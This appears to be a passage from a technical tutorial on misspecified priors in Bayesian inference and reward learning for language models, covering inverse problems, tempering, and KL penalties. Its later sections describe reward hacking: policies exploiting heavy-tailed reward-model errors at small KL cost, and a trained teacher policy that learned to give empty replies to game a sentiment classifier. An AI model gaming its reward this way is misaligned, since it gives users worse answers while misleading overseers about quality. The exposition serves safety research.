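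| The reference model only imitates a trusted source | Little in unfamiliar situations | Behaviour the trusted source would never show | A reference model that asks for help when unsure |

### Too much confidence

In the example of four people rating an answer, the prior had mean 5 and variance 1. Suppose its variance were 0.01 instead, meaning near certainty that the quality lies between 4.8 and 5.2. The ratings still average 8 and have variance 4. After 4 ratings the estimate is 5.03. After 400 it is 6.5, with a 95% interval from about 6.4 to 6.6. If the ratings are unbiased, the true quality is probably between 7.8 and 8.2, well above that interval.

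This prior does give way eventually, but bringing the estimate to 7.9 takes 11,600 ratings. With a prior variance of 1, it takes 116.

The conflict is visible much sooner. Under this prior, the average of four ratings should fall within about 2 points of 5. An average of 8 is three standard deviations away after four ratings and 21 after 400. This shows that the prior and the ratings disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Raters who all add points for a confident tone would produce the same conflict, so a trainer needs gold labels on a few answers before deciding which to correct.

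If the prior is wrong, the trainer can widen it, ideally based on how much quality has varied across earlier answers. The trainer can also use a prior with heavier tails than a Gaussian, such as Student's t distribution. A Gaussian prior pulls the estimate harder the further the data lie from its centre, while the pull of a t distribution eventually weakens, so strongly conflicting data override it.

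A reference model can be overconfident too. Suppose it gives the only correct answer to a prompt a probability of one in a million, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy makes the correct answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others, but it is still wrong 98% of the time, even though the feedback contains no errors. Halving the penalty weight would raise the probability of the correct answer above 99%, although training would have to sample that answer before it could reward it.

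### Ruling out the truth

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, so an answer with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the data are. Suppose the prior is uniform between 1 and 7 and excludes anything higher. If 400 ratings average 8, about 95% of the posterior lies between 6.97 and 7, which gives high confidence to an estimate near 7, the closest value to 8 that the prior allows.

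When there is only one unknown number, it is easy to notice that its estimate sits at the limit of what the prior allows. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) showed in *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* that this sign of a wrong prior can disappear when there are many unknowns. They studied inverse problems, in which a scientist reconstructs something unseen, such as the shape of a landscape, from indirect and noisy measurements, such as gravity readings. A common prior assumes that the landscape is a combination of a few fixed shapes and gives zero probability to anything those shapes can't express.

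One study compared a prior restricted to fixed shapes with a flexible prior on nine simulated problems. The fixed shapes were adequate in two problems, where the restriction cut the error by factors of 8.2 and 3.9. In the other seven, it raised the error by factors of 1.02 to 2.95. The restriction did more harm to the reported uncertainty. Across the benchmarks, the restricted prior's 90% intervals contained the truth between 18% and 87% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for the flexible prior.

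The usual check compares new measurements with the range the fitted model predicts for them. It fails here because scientists often estimate the noise level from the same data, so the estimate includes whatever the fixed shapes leave out. For example, someone who fits a straight line to a wave will treat the wave as scatter, conclude that the instrument is noisy, and find that new measurements fall within the expected range.

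Grozavescu and Girolami measured this by gradually adding structure that the shapes couldn't express. In the table, ρ is the variance of the part of the measurements that the shapes can't reproduce, divided by the variance that noise alone would give it. All the intervals should contain 90%.

| ρ | Fitted noise relative to true noise | Measurements inside their interval | Truth inside its interval | Truth inside its interval, noise level known |
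|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 89.7% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| 1.32 | 1.13 | 89.0% | 54.7% | 50.1% |
| 4.36 | 2.04 | 88.3% | 40.1% | 21.0% |
| 306 | 16.99 | 88.1% | 33.1% | 2.4% |

The measurements look almost equally well predicted in every row, but the intervals for the true values become badly wrong. Knowing the true noise level, for instance from running the instrument with nothing to measure, exposes the problem but doesn't fix it. The intervals then contain the true values even less often, because the inflated noise estimate no longer widens them.

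When the noise level is unknown, the pattern of the errors can still show that the prior is wrong. Random noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas structure the prior omits is usually concentrated in a few. A test for this difference, applied to sets of measurements from the same instrument, gave false alarms in 5.1% of trials where the prior was correct, close to the intended 5%. In a study of real topography, the wrong prior did substantial harm in 32 of 36 settings. The test detected 31 of these using 100 landscapes, while cross-validation detected 8 and the check on new measurements detected 5. The test also gave a positive result in the other four settings, because the prior was slightly wrong there too. A positive result therefore does not show how much the error matters, and the test misses omitted structure that looks exactly like noise.

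### Testing a law before imposing it

A wrong prior can still be worth using when there is little data. Wang (2026), in *SPADE*, gives a simple rule for physical laws that force some combinations of a model's parameters to be zero. Suppose a law removes m parameters, the dataset has n observations, and the noise variance is σ². Let δ measure how far the true system departs from the law. When the measurements are well spread, imposing the law reduces the expected error if

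δ² < mσ²/n

The left-hand side is the error from wrongly setting the m extra parameters to zero, and the right-hand side is the error from estimating them from noisy data. The right-hand side shrinks as the number of observations n grows, so a law that helps with a small dataset can increase the error with a larger one. With m = 10 and σ = 1, the largest tolerable departure is 0.35 for 80 observations and 0.18 for 320.

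The concrete experiments by Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu fit this pattern, because a penalty based on a roughly correct law helped only when there were few samples. Their penalty was also mild enough for the data to override it, unlike the laws in the rule.

In practice δ is unknown, so Wang's method estimates it. It first fits the model without the law. If the parameters the law forbids are no larger than noise would explain, the method imposes the law. Otherwise it keeps those parameters but shrinks them towards zero, by an amount that depends on how far they exceed the noise. The table gives the average squared error when the method estimated 16 parameters from 80 observations, with a law that removed 10 of the parameters.

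| Departure from the law, δ | Law ignored | Law imposed | Wang's method | Penalty set by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.255 | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| 0.2 | 0.255 | 0.127 | 0.135 | 0.129 |
| 0.4 | 0.255 | 0.256 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| 0.6 | 0.255 | 0.471 | 0.239 | 0.227 |
| 0.8 | 0.255 | 0.771 | 0.237 | 0.235 |

Imposing the law stops helping near δ = 0.4, close to the predicted 0.35. Wang's method and a penalty whose weight is set by cross-validation both avoid the large errors in the lower rows. The cross-validated penalty was slightly more accurate whenever the law was false, but Wang's method was faster because it needed one fit instead of 71.

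Imposing a false law can increase error far more than imposing a true one reduces it. In a second experiment, a model learned the motion of a spring-like system under the assumption that energy is conserved. When this was true, the assumption reduced the error from 0.035 to 0.030. With moderate friction, it raised the error to 0.179, and with strong friction to 0.470, more than 13 times the error of the model without it. Grozavescu and Girolami found nearly the reverse, with large gains from true laws and modest losses from false ones. The rule may explain the difference, because the unconstrained model in the friction experiment was already accurate and even a true law could improve it only slightly.

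A trainer may also have several candidate constraints, only some of which are true. Wang tested six, of which three held. Imposing all six gave an error of 1.129, more than ten times the error of 0.106 with none imposed. Testing each constraint separately reduced the error to 0.076.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the law holds when there is little data, because a small dataset may not show even a large departure from it. The method also needs an unconstrained estimate of the parameters the law would remove, and some kinds of data don't provide one.

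### Errors the data cannot reveal

Suppose an instrument measures only the sum of two quantities, and under the prior their difference is independent of the sum, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. After a million measurements, the sum is known almost exactly, but the estimate of the difference and its uncertainty have not changed. If the difference really varies with a standard deviation of 2, a 95% interval contains it only 67% of the time, and no measurement of the sum will reveal this.

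Siahkoohi and Alemohammad (2026), in *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence*, use "blind" for directions that the measurements don't constrain. They point out that a prior can look as if it came from data when it didn't. In medical and seismic imaging, the true image is rarely available, so researchers train generative models on archives of images reconstructed by an older method. That method had to fill in the blind directions by assumption.

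With unlimited data, a prior trained on random samples from the older method's posterior is provably that method's prior moved one step closer to the truth. This step changes the prior only in directions the instrument measures. In the other directions, the old assumption stays the same no matter how often the archive is rebuilt from new measurements with the same instrument.

Most archives are worse, since they store one best reconstruction for each measurement instead of a range of samples. Every stored image then has the single value that the old method filled in for each blind direction. A prior fitted perfectly to such an archive has no uncertainty in those directions, though real generative models have a little because they blur what they learn. In tests on seismic imaging and groundwater flow, the intervals from these learned priors contained the truth less often in the blind directions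 than in the measured ones, a gap that did not appear with priors trained on the truth.

No analysis of the archive can fix this, because two worlds that differ only in the blind directions produce identical measurements and identical archives of best reconstructions. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad proved that any interval computed from these sources either has infinite average length or fails for some possible truth. The evaluators in the study by Lang, Foote and colleagues left the same kind of gap because they saw only part of what an agent did.

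The remedy starts with using the instrument's equations to find which directions it cannot measure, before anyone trains a prior. A few cases where the truth is known then make it possible to calculate reliable intervals. Suppose a hospital has 19 fully measured patients who were not in the archive. For each, it divides the distance between the true value and the prior's prediction by the uncertainty the prior reports. The next patient's ratio is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so there is a 95% chance that it won't be the largest. The hospital can therefore multiply the largest of the 19 ratios by the next patient's reported uncertainty and extend the interval that far on either side of the prediction. Averaged over such groups of patients, the interval contains the truth at least 95% of the time, even if a bad prior makes it wide.

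With fewer than 19 reference cases, this method can't give a finite 95% interval. It also requires the next patient to resemble the earlier ones, which would not hold if a hospital fully measured only its most serious cases.

### When more data makes the estimate worse

In the cases so far, more data either helps or does nothing. Grünwald and van Ommen found cases where it does harm (*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, 2017). They generated points (x, y) for which the best prediction of y was always zero. Half the points were exactly (0, 0), and the rest had random x and noisy y. They then fitted polynomials of many degrees with a standard Bayesian method, which assumed the noise was equally strong everywhere.

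The candidates included the flat line at zero, and the prior gave it reasonable weight. But the posterior favoured complicated polynomials, and as the data accumulated, it shifted to worse ones of even higher degree.

The false assumption about noise causes this. It forces the flat line to use one noise level for both the exact points and the noisy ones, so the line fits neither well. A group of wavy curves can do better. They all pass close to zero at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their average gives confident predictions where the data are exact and uncertain ones where the data are noisy. The posterior therefore puts more weight on these curves, although each one predicts badly on its own. A large gap between the predictions of single curves and those of their average is a warning sign.

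Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to temper the posterior, by raising the probability of the data to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the data)^η

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and smaller values give the evidence less weight. To choose η, SafeBayes goes through the data in order for each candidate value. At each step it draws a single model from the tempered posterior and scores how well that model predicts the next point. It then picks the η with the best total score. Because models are scored individually, a group of bad models can't score well just because their average predicts well.

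For the ratings, setting η = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the noise variance, so with the original prior the estimate from four ratings falls from 6.5 to 6. Tempering works the same way with a KL penalty, where the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). Tempering raises this factor to the power η, which is equivalent to changing the penalty weight from β to β/η. Trainers are therefore tempering when they raise β because the reward model seems unreliable.

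Tempering makes sense only when the evidence is less reliable than the prior. If the prior is wrong, tempering increases the error. With the overconfident prior of variance 0.01 and 400 ratings, an η of 0.5 moves the estimate from 6.5 to 6, further from the 8 that the ratings support.

### Wrong models of human judgement

Training a reward model requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters choose A over B 88% of the time, A's score is 2 points higher. The same choices would also fit raters who value B more by 2 points but usually choose the option they value less.

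Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) made this ambiguity precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). They showed that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. We therefore can't infer anything about a person's reward from their behaviour alone.

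Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to work out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some degenerate explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, the person could be perfectly rational with a reward for doing exactly what they did, perfectly irrational with the opposite reward, or acting by fixed habit and wanting nothing. The explanation that most people would accept, with ordinary wants and a long list of human biases, is probably more complicated. People find it plausible because of their assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

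Designers can get some evidence about planners by asking people to judge sums, proofs or programs whose correctness is known, and measuring when tiredness or a confident tone causes mistakes. They must still assume that the findings apply to questions without known answers, but this assumption is better supported than one made without such tests.

A model of human choice doesn't need to be right in every respect. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors matter when a system infers a reward from someone's behaviour. A common model says that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, and has a parameter for how consistently they do so. Getting this parameter wrong is fairly harmless, because it multiplies the inferred reward by a constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. (The constant does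 matter if the trainer then adds a KL penalty.)

Wrong assumptions about patience can change the inferred ranking of options. Suppose someone takes a small slice of cake now instead of a larger slice in an hour. A system that assumes people don't mind waiting will conclude that this person prefers small slices, and will serve one even when both are ready. More observations of the same choice would only reinforce that conclusion. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models of behaviour are not robust to wrong assumptions about the discount rate or the effects of a person's actions. Their paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even slight errors in the model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

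### Reward errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty relies on enormous reward errors being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors are not rare enough, a policy can earn a very high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference model. This can happen when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

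Suppose that under the reference model, the error in the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻² for every t above 1, so that its average is 2. Now construct a policy that behaves like the reference model, except that it produces outputs with errors above t with probability 10/t. These outputs add at least 10/t × t = 10 to the average proxy reward, and in fact about 20, because errors above t average 2t. The cost of the change in KL divergence is

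(10/t) log[(10/t)/t⁻²] + (1 − 10/t) log[(1 − 10/t)/(1 − t⁻²)]

The table compares this with what the same change requires when the error has a light tail, with probability exp(−t) of exceeding t.

| t | Share of outputs with errors above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

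With the heavy tail, the average proxy reward is about 22 in every row, but the divergence falls towards zero. In the last row, the policy differs from the reference model on one output in 100,000, so its true reward is practically the same. No penalty weight prevents this, because for any weight some policy gets the extra reward with a negligible penalty. With the light tail, making the errors larger doesn't reduce the divergence needed for the same proxy reward.

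The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. At t = 1,000,000, the reference model produces an output with such a large error once in a trillion samples, so a policy would have to get there through smaller errors. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase the reward and the divergence together. They consider methods that cap the divergence or steer it to a target more dangerous, because a policy at the cap can keep raising its score by making its hacks more extreme. To stay within the cap, it then has to hack less often or give worse answers. They expect worse answers, because those lower its score much less than hacking less often would.

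If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, a weaker penalty always brings more true reward. This is because the factor exp(r/β) splits into one part for the true reward and one for the error, so selecting for large errors doesn't interfere with selecting for quality.

Independence between error and quality is a strong condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but only outputs of middling quality, between −1 and 1, have any error. As the required proxy score rises, almost all the outputs that reach it are middling ones with large errors, so their average quality can't exceed 1. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the true reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

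Their evidence on tails comes from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except for an ambiguous result when the larger model scored random tokens. They also searched for sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that, 1% of the time, produced the best sequence they found would raise average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models are small by current standards, so other reward models could still have heavy tails.

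Limiting the reward removes the problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a standard inequality shows that a policy with a KL divergence of 0.082 can gain at most 2 points, and one with 0.00015 at most 0.09. Pass/fail rewards already have such a limit. Ordinary reward hacking can still occur within the limit, as in the three-answer example, where the hack scored only 6. A limit can also distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading system. If its reward were the same for any loss beyond a certain size, the reward would not discourage a ruinous loss any more than a loss of that size.

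### Imitating a trusted source

Trainers use a KL penalty to keep a system close to a reference model that they trust, at least to avoid disasters. But a language model usually imitates human writing, and any such trust should go to the people who wrote the text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to an imitator protects much less than staying close to the people it imitates.

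Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is an excellent copy by the usual measure of imitation, the KL divergence from the person to the imitator, which is 0.01. A policy that takes the action half the time has a divergence of 1.6 from the imitator, which many trainers would accept, but an infinite divergence from the person.

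A good imitator has to leave such gaps because what the person would do in a new situation is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues analysed an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the person's behaviour, with more weight on shorter ones. For any explanation that fits the data, a slightly longer one predicts the same behaviour until some simple event happens for the first time, and then predicts actions that maximise the policy's reward. Until the event happens, both fit the data equally well, so no amount of data reduces the longer one's relative weight. If the longer one takes 20 more bits to describe, that weight is at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A policy can therefore wait for the event and then maximise its reward, with a total KL divergence of no more than about 14 nats.

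That penalty is for the policy's whole lifetime, so spread over a million words it is negligible per word. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that the data doesn't contain, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this progress is slower than the growth of any computable function that increases without limit. The argument concerns an imitator that nobody can build, and it assumes that the policy is capable enough to find a strategy that earns almost the maximum reward. The result is alarming only if such strategies are harmful.

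An experiment tested whether real systems behave similarly by training a policy based on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The policy played a teacher talking to a student, whose replies came from the original model. The reward was how positive each reply sounded to an automatic classifier, which gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The policy's design kept its total KL divergence from the original model within a fixed limit of 10 or 20 per conversation.

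With a budget of 20, the policy learned to give empty replies. It used much of the budget on the first few. After that, the original model also predicted more empty replies, so continuing used almost none of the budget and earned a steady reward. With a budget of 10, the policy used nearly all of it on the same change and only partly succeeded. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the trained policy's in 85% of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89% at a budget of 20.

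With a budget of 10, a policy can always do something that the original model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. In longer conversations with the same budget of 20, silence took up a larger share of the turns, so a limit on the divergence per word can make a policy seem safer than it is. The experiment supports the claim that a small divergence budget is enough for a policy to redirect an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that reward-maximising strategies are simple in general.

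Replacing KL divergence with another common measure wouldn't solve the problem. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies assign to the same set of outputs. A 5% limit on it would let a policy take a disastrous action up to 5% of the time, even if the reference model perfectly copied someone who would never take that action. A KL penalty prevents this because any action with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero.

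Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a different reference model, an imitator that keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two explanations remain. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The imitator takes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C never. The remaining 10% of the time, it asks the person for help. It asks more often when the explanations disagree more.

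If the explanations the imitator considers include the correct one, it never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Actions the person would never take are ruled out. The imitator asks for help less often as it learns, but a person has to remain available.

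Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate the set of explanations, but they hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, since its members might all leave out the same possibility. The guarantee also depends on the imitator's prior. If the correct explanation starts with a weight of one in a million, the set must include explanations with a relative weight of less than 5 in 100 million to have a 95% chance of always containing it, and a larger set means more requests for help. The guarantee doesn't apply if the correct explanation starts with a weight of zero.
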